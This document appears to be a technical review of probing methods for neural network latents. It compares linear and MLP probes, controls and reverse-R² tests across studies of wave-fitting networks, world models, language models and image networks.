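Suppose we send the frequencies of 1,600 waves in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. On one set of latents, a probe reaches an R² of 0.9375 after 100 waves, so it saves 2 bits on each of the other 1,500, or 3,000 bits in total. On another set, the probe's R² is 0 after 100 and 200 waves, 0.75 after 400 and 0.9375 after 800, so it saves 400 × 1 + 800 × 2 = 2,000 bits. Both probes end with the same R², but the larger saving shows that the frequency is easier to learn from the first set of latents.

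### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe because it gives the tightest bound on information. They reject the worry that a probe might learn the task, because they see no difference between learning the task and finding the information. In their view, if a probe learns to compute frequency from the latents, the latents contain the information needed to compute it.

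They also object to control tasks. The best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Probes that are bad at memorising therefore score higher on selectivity, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspected that the probe was combining features in ways that misrepresented ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more accurate probes make fewer errors overall, so a weaker probe would mislead researchers more often.

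If pooling may have destroyed information about our waves' frequency, the strongest probe is the best test of whether any remains. If we know that the latents still determine the frequency, the useful measurement is how simple a probe can be and still recover the frequency.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a different problem with control tasks. They compared ordinary probes on the language model GPT-2 with a method that trains a prefix of artificial tokens, puts it before the input and reads the answer from the model's own next-token prediction. These are the accuracies for parts of speech and for random word tags:

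| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the untrained network, the prefix did little better than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself. But on the trained network it had the lowest selectivity of the three, which suggests the opposite. These results conflict because a control score measures how easily a particular probe can identify words from particular latents, not just the probe's capacity. All three scores on random tags fell when the network was replaced, as the last column shows. The prefix's failure on random weights is also ambiguous, since a noisy network may prevent the prefix from working.

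Hewitt and Liang had already used this dependence to compare layers. A linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. They suggest that the probe relies less on word identity at the second layer because word identity is harder to read there.

### Restrained nonlinear probes

Probes between a weighted sum and a large MLP in size are also useful. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* starts from a linear decoder and adds MLPs of increasing width, each of which begins training at the linear solution. Martini and colleagues varied the size of their probe for the pendulum's angle. On two-dimensional latents, increasing the probe from 162 adjustable numbers to about 17,000 reduced the average error by 15 per cent, and increasing it to 2.1 million reduced the error by less than 1 per cent more. Such a plateau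 shows that the result doesn't depend on an enormous probe, but the probe could still be doing some of the computation, because even a small MLP can turn a position on a ring into an angle.

In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) limit their pendulum probe by passing the latents through fixed random nonlinear features and training only a weighted sum of the results. The functions such a probe can fit depend on the latents' coordinates, which is a drawback by Lee and Kondor's criterion.

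Degree-2 polynomials don't have this problem, but a full one needs 18,721 coefficients on 192 latents, so Lee and Kondor use a smaller version built from a few products of weighted sums:

p̂ = Σ (uᵣ·h + aᵣ)(vᵣ·h + cᵣ) + w·h + b

This probe has 579 trainable parameters with one product and 965 with two. One product is enough to compute a disc's colour in Othello from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Two are enough to compute A² from A cos φ and A sin φ. These probes also do some of the computation themselves, but we know exactly what kind of calculation they had to do.

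Lee and Kondor tested the idea on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on a product of two features. In three language models, they combined the outputs of 30 linear probes on each word. A linear combination reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, a full degree-2 polynomial reached 0.82 to 0.87, and a single product reached 0.90 to 0.96. The full polynomial fitted the training data almost perfectly, so it probably scored lower than the single product because of overfitting.

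Limiting the probe to a few products of individual latents would be less safe. In a synthetic test, Lee and Kondor selected 50 such terms and then changed the coordinates of the latents. When they used the same terms in the new coordinates, R² fell to −18.3. However, their argument for ignoring coordinates is exact only at a network's final layer, and they leave open which changes of coordinates matter in earlier layers.

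### Measurements that change the network

Some researchers test what a network has learned by fine-tuning it, which means training its weights further on the target. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with probes on a frozen transformer that predicts orbits. The target was the gravitational force, and the test orbits came from conditions outside the training range.

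| Method | Correlation with true force | Mean error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw input | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on frozen latents | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| MLP probe on frozen latents | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The network appears to have learned nothing about gravity when judged by full fine-tuning alone, apparently because fine-tuning removed information that its narrow data did not require. The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, while the original training data covered a range. Among the units that fine-tuning changed most, the best correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while those with mass were unaffected.

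Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. On simulated supernovae, networks predicted the next step poorly, and a linear probe for internal energy had a mean error of 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, so the improvement came from the new training.

Internò and colleagues class MLP probes with fine-tuning as invasive methods, but their results don't support treating the two alike. An MLP probe on frozen latents can't alter the network, and on orbits it performed about as well as the linear probe. On supernovae its error was still 126 per cent, so the network's failure was still evident. The MLP probe was also useful for comparing layers of the orbit network. It beat the linear probe in the early layers, but the linear probe caught up in later ones.

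Even a linear probe can gain capacity if it has separate weights for each time step. When Internò and colleagues fitted one, the correlation on orbits rose to 0.96 and the mean error halved to 12 per cent. The force changes direction as a planet moves, and a probe whose weights change over time can follow that rotation by itself.

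## What have linear and MLP probes found where the true parameters are known?

Sharma and colleagues fitted linear and MLP probes to networks that process almost the same waves as our running example. They also fitted both to an untrained network, so their results show how much the probe gap for frequency depends on training.

### Frequency in prior-data fitted networks

A prior-data fitted network receives the time and height of the wave at the known points, called the context, and only the time at the query points. It predicts a distribution of heights at each query time. Because every training example is new, memorising functions doesn't help, and the network has to use the context to determine how the current function behaves.

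In the main comparison, the linear probe's R² for frequency ranged from 0.967 to 1.000 across networks, and the MLP probe's R² was always within 0.027 of the linear probe's. The largest difference was on VA-PFN, a six-layer network that Sharma and colleagues trained themselves. The MLP probe scored slightly lower there because of how it was fitted.

In hertz, the linear probe's typical error ranged from 0.24 at the lowest score to less than 0.03 where R² rounds to 1.000.

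Another of their networks, DVA-PFN, helps to show where the frequency becomes available, because its attention weights depend only on the times and the values they combine depend only on the heights. The network therefore encodes each height separately before attention. On these encodings, even MLP probes had an R² of 0. We should expect this after pooling, because the average of separately encoded heights depends only on how often the wave takes each height, and over whole cycles a sine wave of fixed amplitude has the same distribution of heights at every frequency. Recovering the frequency requires the order of the heights, and attention is the network's first step that combines heights from different times.

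Sharma and colleagues tested whether these networks encode frequency only because their training data contained oscillations. They trained nanoTabPFN, a small network, on data generated by decision trees, which produce steps instead of waves. A linear probe on one version still recovered the frequency of sine waves with an R² of 0.989, and the score rose steadily during training. They suggest that any network of this kind has to estimate how fast a function varies, because that determines which context points are relevant to a query. For example, a point 0.1 seconds from the query has nearly the same height on a 0.5 Hz wave but the opposite height on a 5 Hz wave, where it is half a cycle away.

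They also tested TabPFN 2.5 on random functions that are not waves. These came from Gaussian processes, which generate random functions whose bumps have a typical width, called the lengthscale. The generative parameter is 1 divided by the lengthscale, which plays the role of a frequency. Two correlations took the place of a trained probe:

- The first compares the distance between two functions' latents with the difference in their frequencies. It was positive for all three families of functions and for inputs with 1 to 10 dimensions, ranging from 0.33 to 0.88.
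- The second compares the frequency with the latents' first principal component, which is the direction in which they vary most. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.95.

Neither measure has weights that could be fitted to the parameter, so probe capacity can't explain the results. The correlations were weakest for functions of one or two variables, and Sharma and colleagues have no explanation for this.

The first principal component is also important for sine waves. With 120 context points per wave, a linear probe on that component alone had an R² of 0.714, compared with 0.889 for all 192 components and 0.196 for the other 191. On random functions of five variables, probes on the first component and on the rest performed about equally, with R² values of 0.422 and 0.416.

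### A gap that training closes

On the trained DVA-PFN, the linear and MLP probes both had an R² of at least 0.99 for the frequency of a single wave and for the mixing weight of two combined waves. When Sharma and colleagues refitted the probes on the same architecture with random weights, the linear probe's R² fell to 0.18 for frequency and 0.64 for the mixing weight, but the MLP probe still recovered both parameters.

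The untrained network therefore has a probe gap of about 0.8 for frequency, even though it has learned nothing, because the MLP probe computes frequency itself. The rise in the linear probe's score from 0.18 to at least 0.99 is the evidence that training changed how the network encodes frequency.

Training made less difference for the mixing weight. With random phases, a linear probe on the raw samples has an R² of 0. Random, untrained layers raised the score to 0.64 and training added about 0.35, so reporting only the trained score would have made the whole improvement look like the result of training.

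Both the linear and MLP probes failed on the untrained Othello network of Li and colleagues. Finding the frequency of a noiseless wave takes far less computation than replaying a game with all its flipped discs, so an MLP probe can find the frequency from almost any latents that preserve the wave. The untrained-network control is therefore especially important for simple parameters such as frequency.

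Sharma and colleagues also trained a much larger decoder on DVA-PFN's latents. It estimates a function's whole frequency spectrum and from that computes a kernel, which describes how strongly the function's values at two points tend to vary together. On smooth random functions, the decoder's error was 0.006. The error rose to 0.519 when they applied the trained decoder to latents from an untrained network. This control is limited because they did not retrain the decoder on the untrained network's latents, and a decoder fitted to one network's latents would fail on another's even if those contained the same information in different coordinates.

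In a second, more useful control, they trained the same kind of decoder directly on the raw points, together with a new encoder. The best of three runs matched the decoder trained on latents, so the frozen latents had preserved the information the decoder needed but did not improve final accuracy. Using the latents did make training more reliable, since the other two runs on raw points collapsed to a constant output.

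### Two waves at once

Scores fall when the probe has to recover more parameters. For signals made of two waves, a linear probe on DVA-PFN had an average R² of only 0.50 across the two frequencies and two amplitudes. The MLP probe did little better, with 0.560 for signals with four unknown parameters, so the low linear score is mostly not due to nonlinearity that this MLP could fit.

The average also combines very different scores for individual parameters. An earlier version of Sharma and colleagues' paper, *Amortized Spectral Kernel Discovery via Prior-Data Fitted Network*, reports an R² above 0.92 for both frequencies but only about 0.14 for the amplitudes.

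Part of this failure comes from rescaling the signals, which preserves only the ratio of the two amplitudes. That ratio determines the mixing weight, but it doesn't determine the two amplitudes when they vary independently. The logarithm of one amplitude can still be predicted from the ratio with an R² of 0.5, so rescaling probably doesn't explain the whole failure. Mean pooling is another likely cause.

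Sharma and colleagues do not say which wave counts as the first. The high scores for both frequencies and for the mixing weight imply that they used a consistent rule.

Phase was random in these experiments, and the probes were never trained to predict it. In the earlier version of the paper, when only the phase of a wave changed, the pooled latents moved slightly and traced a closed loop in a plot of their principal components. This hints that the latents contain the cosine and sine of the phase, which would produce such a loop. Because the loop is small, a strong ridge penalty could suppress it, so a linear probe for phase would need a carefully chosen penalty.

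### Frequency bands in Chronos

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* tests whether linear probes can tell frequency bands apart in Chronos-Bolt, a network that forecasts time series. The inputs were sine waves between 2 and 250 Hz, each with 512 samples covering one second. There were seven tasks, each of which divided some range of frequencies into a lower and an upper band. The paper measures the description length of the labels and reports the saving relative to guessing:

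saving = 1 − L / L_uniform

L is the code length with the probe, and L_uniform is the code length if both bands are equally likely for every wave. The saving was close to 1 after each of the four decoder blocks. The study did not use an MLP probe, but one could have added almost nothing because the linear probes were already close to perfect.

The saving was lower after the output layer, where accuracy ranged from 86 per cent on the lowest-frequency task to more than 99 per cent on the highest. The paper concludes that frequency becomes less accessible at this stage. A simpler explanation may be that the output layer forecasts only the next 64 samples, or an eighth of a second. A 2 Hz wave completes only a quarter of a cycle in that time, so low frequencies are hard to tell apart even in an accurate forecast.

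Accuracy also dropped at a few isolated frequencies, including 32, 112, 160 and 224 Hz. Chronos-Bolt divides its input into patches of 16 samples. A patch holds exactly one cycle at 32 Hz and a whole number of cycles at any multiple of 32 Hz, so all patches of such a wave are identical. The paper attributes the failures mainly to this, but accuracy did not drop at 96 Hz, which is a multiple of 32, and did drop at 112 Hz, which is not.

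The probes may also have failed at some frequencies because they had too few examples. The study created examples of each frequency by shifting the wave one sample at a time and keeping only distinct windows. An odd frequency allows up to 511 distinct windows, subject to a cap, but 32, 160 and 224 Hz allow only 15, and 112 Hz allows 31, because their samples repeat sooner. The probes therefore had very few training examples at the frequencies where they failed, and their accuracy at those frequencies was measured on only a few test windows. Drawing phases from a continuous range would give every frequency the same number of examples and separate the two explanations.

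The conclusions are also limited because the study split the windows at random. Every well-sampled frequency could appear in the training data, leaving only the phases new in the test. A probe could in principle memorise which frequencies belong to the upper band. A control that gave each frequency a fixed random label could detect this, but the study's control can't because it gives every window its own random label.

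### A pendulum in two dimensions and in eight

The pendulum study by Martini and colleagues shows how the number of latents affects the comparison between linear and MLP probes. Their network compresses two successive video frames into a few latents and is trained so that these latents predict those of the next time step. The videos show a real pendulum, whose true angle and angular velocity were measured. With two latents, the network arranged the pendulum's states around the origin of the latent space. The pendulum's angle determined the direction from the origin, and its angular velocity determined the distance.

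Angular velocity is therefore encoded in the same way as the amplitude in our pair of latents A cos φ and A sin φ. A weighted sum of the two latents would probably recover little of it. But the probe that Martini and colleagues call linear computes 512 fixed random nonlinear features of the latents, then fits a weighted sum of those features by ridge regression. This probe can fit nonlinear functions of the latents, so its scores don't measure linear decodability.

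They trained ten networks of each size and measured the root-mean-square error of each probe for the pendulum's angle, in degrees:

| Probe | 2 latents, best network | 2 latents, average | 8 latents, best network | 8 latents, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 random features | 1.62 | 15.79 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| MLP, two layers of 128 units | 0.28 | 13.49 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

On the best network with two latents, the MLP probe's error was almost six times smaller than the random-feature probe's. This difference would have been hard to see in R². If the angles were spread evenly around the circle, the R² for the cosine and sine would be about 1 − ε², where ε is the error in radians. That gives 0.9992 for the random-feature probe and 0.99998 for the MLP probe, a gap of less than 0.001.

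The averages for two latents are much larger than the best errors because some networks failed to learn a good arrangement. The errors had a standard deviation of about 15 degrees across the ten networks, whereas the two probes' averages differed by only 2.3 degrees. A researcher who trained only one network could easily mistake a bad training run for a property of the method.

With eight latents, the MLP probe had no advantage, but this does not show that the extra latents made the angle linearly decodable. Most of the variation in the eight latents lies in two principal components, and a plot of those two shows that no straight line separates the angles well. Martini and colleagues also describe the angle as nonlinearly encoded. Fixed random features evidently work well with the eight latents, but testing whether a weighted sum of the latents is enough would require an ordinary linear probe.

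In the same experiments, when the network received only one frame at a time, both probes recovered the angle but had large errors for angular velocity. A single picture of a pendulum does not show how fast it is moving, so no probe could have done well. With two frames, the error for angular velocity dropped sharply. The network also needed about 256 training videos for accurate recovery of angular velocity, compared with about four to eight for the angle.

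### Objects in world models

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, so we might expect its latents to contain the positions of objects. Maes and colleagues tested this in Push-T, a simulated task where an agent pushes a block into a target position. They compared three world models. LeWorldModel and PLDM learn their latents from the task's images, while DINO-WM uses features from a frozen image network trained on about 124 million images.

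They report mean squared error and correlation, but we can convert their results to R². For a well-calibrated probe, the mean squared error equals (1 − r²) times the variance of the target. LeWorldModel's linear probe for the agent's location had a correlation of 0.974 and an error of 0.052, which implies a variance of about 1. Nearly all the other entries imply the same, so the targets were apparently standardised, and R² is 1 minus the error:

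| Quantity | Network | Linear R² | MLP R² | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent location | DINO-WM | −0.888 | 0.997 | 1.885 |
| | PLDM | 0.910 | 0.986 | 0.076 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.948 | 0.996 | 0.048 |
| Block location | DINO-WM | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| | PLDM | 0.878 | 0.989 | 0.111 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.028 |
| Block angle | DINO-WM | 0.950 | 0.991 | 0.041 |
| | PLDM | 0.554 | 0.944 | 0.390 |
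| | LeWorldModel | 0.813 | 0.979 | 0.166 |

For the agent's location, DINO-WM ranks last of the three networks with the linear probe but first with the MLP. The linear probe's predictions on DINO-WM still had a correlation of 0.977 with the true locations, the highest of the three, so DINO-WM's encoding of location is not strongly nonlinear. After a straight-line correction, these predictions would have an R² of 0.955, and the gap between the two probes would shrink from 1.885 to about 0.04.

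The predictions must therefore have had the wrong offset or scale. Least squares with a constant term would not produce such an error on test data that resemble the training data, so either this probe's training went wrong or the test frames differed from the training frames in a way that shifted DINO-WM's features. Either way, the reversed ranking reflects calibration rather than how the network encodes the agent's location.

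The two probes also rank the models differently for the block's location. DINO-WM scores better with the linear probe, and LeWorldModel scores better with the MLP. But the MLP scores differ by only 0.001, which is too little to establish a ranking. For the block's angle, both probes rank the models in the same order.

The largest credible gap in the table is PLDM's 0.390 for the block's angle. Angles also have the largest gap on LeWorldModel. If the probes were trained to predict the angle as a single number, the jump where it wraps around could account for some of this. We could tell how much of the gap was due to the networks by training the probes to predict the angle's cosine and sine instead.

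LeWorldModel's training may also create a small gap by itself. One of its two training objectives pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction. Any weighted sum of such latents is also Gaussian, but the position of an agent that moves around a bounded area may be closer to uniform. The highest possible squared correlation between a uniform variable and a Gaussian one is

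3/π ≈ 0.955

A linear probe could not score above this limit even if the latents determined such a position exactly, but an MLP probe could undo the distortion and reach 1. LeWorldModel's linear R² for the agent's location is 0.948, just below the limit. Its R² for the block's location is 0.971, which is above the limit, so either the block's positions were not uniform or the latents were not exactly Gaussian. A gap of about 0.05 between linear and MLP probes could still be a side effect of the training objective.

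Probe scores did not predict how well the networks performed the task. Gao and Xu (2026) report in *Fast LeWorldModel* that planning on Push-T succeeded 96 per cent of the time with LeWorldModel, 78 per cent with PLDM and 74 per cent with DINO-WM. PLDM did slightly better than DINO-WM even though it had the lowest MLP scores for all three quantities. These probes do not measure how accurately a network predicts future latents or whether distances between latents reflect progress towards the goal, and planning also depends on both.

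### Places and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, compared linear and MLP probes on Llama-2 language models. They gave the models news headlines and the names of places, people and works, and probed the latents for coordinates and dates. They fitted the linear probes by ridge regression and used MLP probes with one hidden layer. The MLP probes brought almost no improvement on any dataset, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as evidence that the models represent space and time linearly.

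Coordinates and dates have known true values, but they are not generative parameters in the strict sense, because nobody set them to produce the text. A researcher can't vary a city's latitude while keeping everything else about the city the same, so a probe might rely on other facts correlated with location, such as the country.

The meaning of a small gap between the linear and MLP probes also depends on the dataset. On the world map, the linear probe scored well above Garg's spelling floor, so a small gap suggests that it found most of the available information about location. In New York City, the linear probe barely exceeded the floor, so a small gap suggests only that neither probe found much information about location beyond the names themselves.

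### What the studies have in common

In most of these comparisons, the MLP probe's score is near its maximum and varies little between networks. On Push-T, for instance, it ranges from 0.944 to 0.999, while the linear R² ranges from 0.554 to 0.994 even without the miscalibrated entry. The inputs are mostly clean and determine the parameters almost exactly, so a nonlinear probe can usually recover them. Differences between trained networks, or between trained and untrained ones, appear mainly in the linear score.

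Training and depth also tend to raise linear scores more than MLP scores. The random-weight control on DVA-PFN shows this most clearly, and the orbit network of Internò and colleagues shows a similar pattern across its layers. In both cases, a nonlinear probe could already find the parameter, and training or depth made it easier to extract.

The size of the gap seems to depend on the number of latents and on the kind of parameter. Frequency in networks with a hundred or more latents gives gaps near zero. Gaps were larger for a block's angle, and for a pendulum's angle with only two latents. But these cases come from different studies, and differences in the probes could account for some of the pattern:

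| Study | Linear probe | MLP probe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Ridge regression, λ = 1 | Layers of 256, 128 and 64 units | R² |
| *Preliminary Insights in Chronos* | Linear classifier, trained online | None | Description length, accuracy |
| Martini and colleagues | Ridge regression on 512 random features, λ = 0.001 | Two layers of 128 units | Error in degrees |
| Maes and colleagues | Linear | MLP | Squared error, correlation |

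We can't calculate a typical probe gap from these results. The probes described as linear range from a true weighted sum to one that can fit curves, the scores are in different units, and only some can be converted to R². Fixed ridge penalties also make the results harder to compare.

The studies also cover the parameters unevenly. Frequency is a common target, but none of the wave studies here reports an R² for phase, and the only amplitude scores come from mixtures of waves whose absolute size had been removed. To measure the gap for all three parameters of our sine wave, a study would have to keep the original amplitudes, use the cosine and sine of the phase as targets, and fit both probes to trained and untrained copies of the same network.

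## Does a small gap show that the parameter is represented linearly?

Gurnee and Tegmark inferred from the small gap between their linear and MLP probes that language models represent space and time linearly. A small gap between two high scores doesn't establish that. Suppose a parameter z is uniform between −1 and 1, and a network encodes it in two latents:

h = (z, 10z²)

If a parameter z ranges from −1 to 1 and the two latents are z and 10z², a linear probe can recover z exactly by putting a weight of 1 on the first latent and 0 on the second. Its R² is 1, which an MLP probe can't improve on, so the gap is 0. But the latents for z = −1 and z = 1 are 2 apart, while those for z = 0 and z = 1 are about 10 apart. A planner that measured progress towards z = 1 by distance between latents would therefore rank z = −1 as closer than z = 0, even though the linear probe is perfect.

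We can detect the curve by swapping the roles of parameter and latents. Reverse R² is the share of the latents' total variance that a linear function of the parameter accounts for. The first latent has variance 1/3, and z predicts all of it. The second has variance 100 × 4/45 = 8.89 and zero covariance with z, so a linear function of z predicts none of it:

reverse R² = 0.33 / (0.33 + 8.89) = 0.04

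High scores with a small gap show only that the parameter is linearly decodable over the sampled range. The code can change outside that range. Suppose a latent equals the frequency up to 4 Hz and stays at 4 for all faster waves. Both probes can score 1 on waves below 4 Hz, but a linear probe fitted to those waves predicts 4 Hz for a 5 Hz wave.

### Linear world models

Kutluozen and colleagues define a stronger property than linear decodability. Let z̃ be the parameters after rescaling, so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. A network implements a linear world model of these parameters if its latents have the form

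h = Wz̃ + μ + ε

Here W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant vector, and ε is the part of the latents that is uncorrelated with the parameters. The variance of ε is at most σ² times the variance of Wz̃. If σ² is 0, the latents are an exact linear function of the parameters, plus a constant.

The definition sets no cut-off for σ², so whether a parameter is represented linearly is a matter of degree. For the parabola, the smallest possible σ² is 8.89/0.33, or about 27. Reverse R² equals 1/(1 + σ²) for the smallest possible σ², so it puts the same ratio on a scale from 0 to 1.

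The leftover part ε can come from curvature, as in the parabola, or from other things the network encodes. In our noiseless sine waves, A, f and φ fully determine the input, so ε can only contain nonlinear functions of those three. In photographs, ε can also contain any other properties of the scene the network encodes that the researcher didn't list as parameters.

### Why random features can be enough

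A large collection of nonlinear features, like those an untrained network computes, is at the other end of the scale. Random-feature theory bounds how many of these features a linear probe needs.

Let ψ(x; ω) be a feature of the input x that depends on random weights ω. For a broad class of smooth parameters, we can write the parameter as a weighted average over all the features that the random weights could produce:

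p(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)]

A network with d random features contains a sample of d of them. If a linear probe gives feature i the weight β(ωᵢ)/d, its prediction is a sample average whose expected value is exactly p(x). Like any sample average, it becomes more accurate as the sample grows. Its expected squared error is at most

K²B² / d

where K is the largest value a feature can take and B² is the mean square of β. Parameters that are easy to build from these features have a small B.

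If K²B² is ten times the variance of the parameter, 100 random features allow an expected R² of at least 0.9, and 1,000 allow at least 0.99. The argument does not involve training the network.

The theorem shows that good probe weights exist, but finding them may take more data than we have. B can also be very large, so a few hundred features may not be enough. For example, a linear probe for frequency on the untrained DVA-PFN reached an R² of only 0.18.

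### Three further tests

Because a linear probe can score 1 at either end of the scale, Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that examine the latents more directly.

**Reverse R²** needs a ceiling for comparison. A linear function of r independent parameters can vary in at most r directions, and no r directions contain more variance than the first r principal components. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the principal components in decreasing order, then

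reverse R² ≤ (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

For the parabola, the ceiling is 0.96, so the score of 0.04 is low. But if we probe for three parameters in 192 latents with equal variance in every direction, the ceiling is 3/192 ≈ 0.016, even when the network stores each parameter exactly in its own latent.

Reverse R² also depends on the scale of the latents and on how we encode the parameter. With h = (z, z²) instead of (z, 10z²), it would be 0.79. If the latents are cos φ and sin φ, reverse R² is 1 when we use the cosine and sine as parameters but 0.30 when we use the raw angle.

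**Spectral concentration** measures how well the parameters account for the main directions in which the latents vary. We take the first r principal components, rescale each to variance 1, and compute reverse R² for those alone. The first principal component of the parabola is the latent 10z², which is uncorrelated with z, so the parabola's spectral concentration is 0.

For one parameter and one component, this score is their squared correlation. The R² of 0.714 that Sharma and colleagues found for frequency on the first principal component of TabPFN 2.5 is therefore also an estimate of its spectral concentration.

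**Transfer** means fitting the probe under one condition and testing it under another, such as a different drawing style or a new range of the parameters. A linear world model should pass, but so would the parabola if its latents followed the same formula in the new range. Low scores on the three tests are evidence against a linear world model, but high scores don't prove there is one.

For our sine waves, we would fit a linear regression from A, f, cos φ and sin φ to each of the 192 latents. Reverse R² is 1 minus the ratio of the total squared error on test waves to the latents' total variance. The ceiling uses the first four principal components because there are four regressors.

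### A simulation with two parameters

Kutluozen and colleagues tried the tests on simulated data that depended on only two parameters, drawn uniformly from a square. They passed the parameters through 256 fixed random cosine functions and gave the results to a two-layer network with up to 1,024 latents. They trained some networks, together with a linear output layer, to report the two parameters, and left others with random weights. Some of the trained networks had weight decay. These are the results with 1,024 latents, where forward R² means the ordinary score of a linear probe:

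| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

The random networks already had a forward R² close to 1 with about 100 latents, as the theory predicts.

Weight decay probably matters because it penalises large weights in the output layer. If a parameter lies along a direction in which the latents have a standard deviation of only 0.01, the output layer needs a weight of 100 to produce an output with a standard deviation of 1. Training with weight decay therefore tends to produce latents in which the parameters account for much of the variance. With weight decay, the first two principal components accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 25 per cent in the random network.

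The network trained with weight decay was still strongly nonlinear. A ReLU network applies a different linear formula in each region of its input space, and 2,000 test points fell into about 1,988 regions. The network used this nonlinearity to undo the random cosines.

The other two tests were less decisive. For random networks, spectral concentration rose from 0.16 with 4 latents to 0.71 with 1,024, so a wide random network can have a fairly concentrated spectrum. In the transfer test, probes fitted near the centre of the square were tested further out. At large widths, probes on random networks did almost as well as probes on trained ones.

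### DINOv3 and other image networks

To test real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues created SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes in two drawing styles, with 10,000 scenes in each. Every scene contains four people and two animals, and the parameters were their 12 position coordinates. In the 768 latents of DINOv3-B/16, a pretrained image network, linear probes recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88, which many researchers would take as evidence of a linear representation. Reverse R² was only 0.18, though still far above the 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights.

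Cross-validating the ridge penalty doubled the random network's forward R² from 0.33 to 0.66 but raised the pretrained network's only from 0.88 to 0.91. The random network was more sensitive to the penalty because its latents had 14 to 29 times less total variance. Reverse R² changed by at most 0.004.

The next table uses cross-validated penalties. It also includes raw pixels and two other sets of images, dSprites and 3D Shapes, which show single objects on plain backgrounds:

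| Images | Representation | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | DINOv3, pretrained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| | DINOv3, random weights | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| | Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| dSprites | DINOv3, pretrained | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| | DINOv3, random weights | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3, pretrained | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
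| | DINOv3, random weights | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained networks lie between a random feature map and a linear world model. On SVG-World, pretraining raised forward R² by a factor of 1.4 and reverse R² by a factor of about 8. It also raised spectral concentration from 0.03 to 0.26.

Pretraining may have preserved a linear structure that was already in the images, and that random weights mostly lose, rather than created one. Raw pixels from images shrunk to 32 by 32 had a higher forward R² than the pretrained network and almost the same reverse R². Averaging DINOv3's latents over image patches gave a higher reverse R² of 0.28, or 0.47 of the ceiling, but this is only slightly above the pixels' share of the ceiling. A comparison with random weights alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

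On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the random network had a much higher reverse R². Its latents varied in only a few directions on these datasets, and most of that variation was linear in the parameters. When an image contains one object, the object's position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels, so a network whose latents stay close to its input can get a high reverse R² without learning anything.

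How the target parameters are coded can change whether the pretrained or the random network ranks higher. On 3D Shapes, the pretrained network's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the random network's when cyclic parameters were written as a cosine and sine, but 0.08 higher when every parameter was written as a single number.

Larger networks can have better probe scores but be further from a linear world model. From the smallest to the largest of the three DINOv3 networks, forward R² on SVG-World rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. This is reasonable for a general-purpose network, which has many things to encode besides the twelve coordinates of the cartoon people and animals.

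The transfer results favoured the pretrained network more. When the drawing style changed, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. For CLIP, however, the correlation across styles was similar with pretrained weights (0.34) and random ones (0.31).

Kutluozen and colleagues state several limits to their tests. A low score means that the chosen parameters don't dominate the latents, but the latents may still have other structure. Reverse R² and spectral concentration can also be too low for a parameter that the network encodes faithfully along a curve or in a direction with little variance. The networks in the simulation learned with the true parameters as labels, whereas DINOv3 learned without labels, so weight decay may not have the same effect on it. The tests also need a list of parameters,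 which most photographs lack. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained networks reached 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling, and random networks reached 7 to 11 per cent.

### When linear latents defeat a linear probe

A linear probe can also fail on latents that are an exact linear function of the parameters. This happens under superposition, when a network encodes more features than it has latents, so the features' directions overlap.

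Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with two features and one latent. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the latent is their difference:

h = f₁ − f₂

The latent is exactly linear in the features, so reverse R² is 1. But half of its variance comes from f₂, so a linear probe for f₁ has an R² of only 0.5, however small p is. A ReLU does much better because the positive part of h equals f₁ unless both features are 1. Its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or 0.95 for p = 0.05. The gap is then 0.45, even though the representation is linear. The curved representation in the parabola example had no gap.

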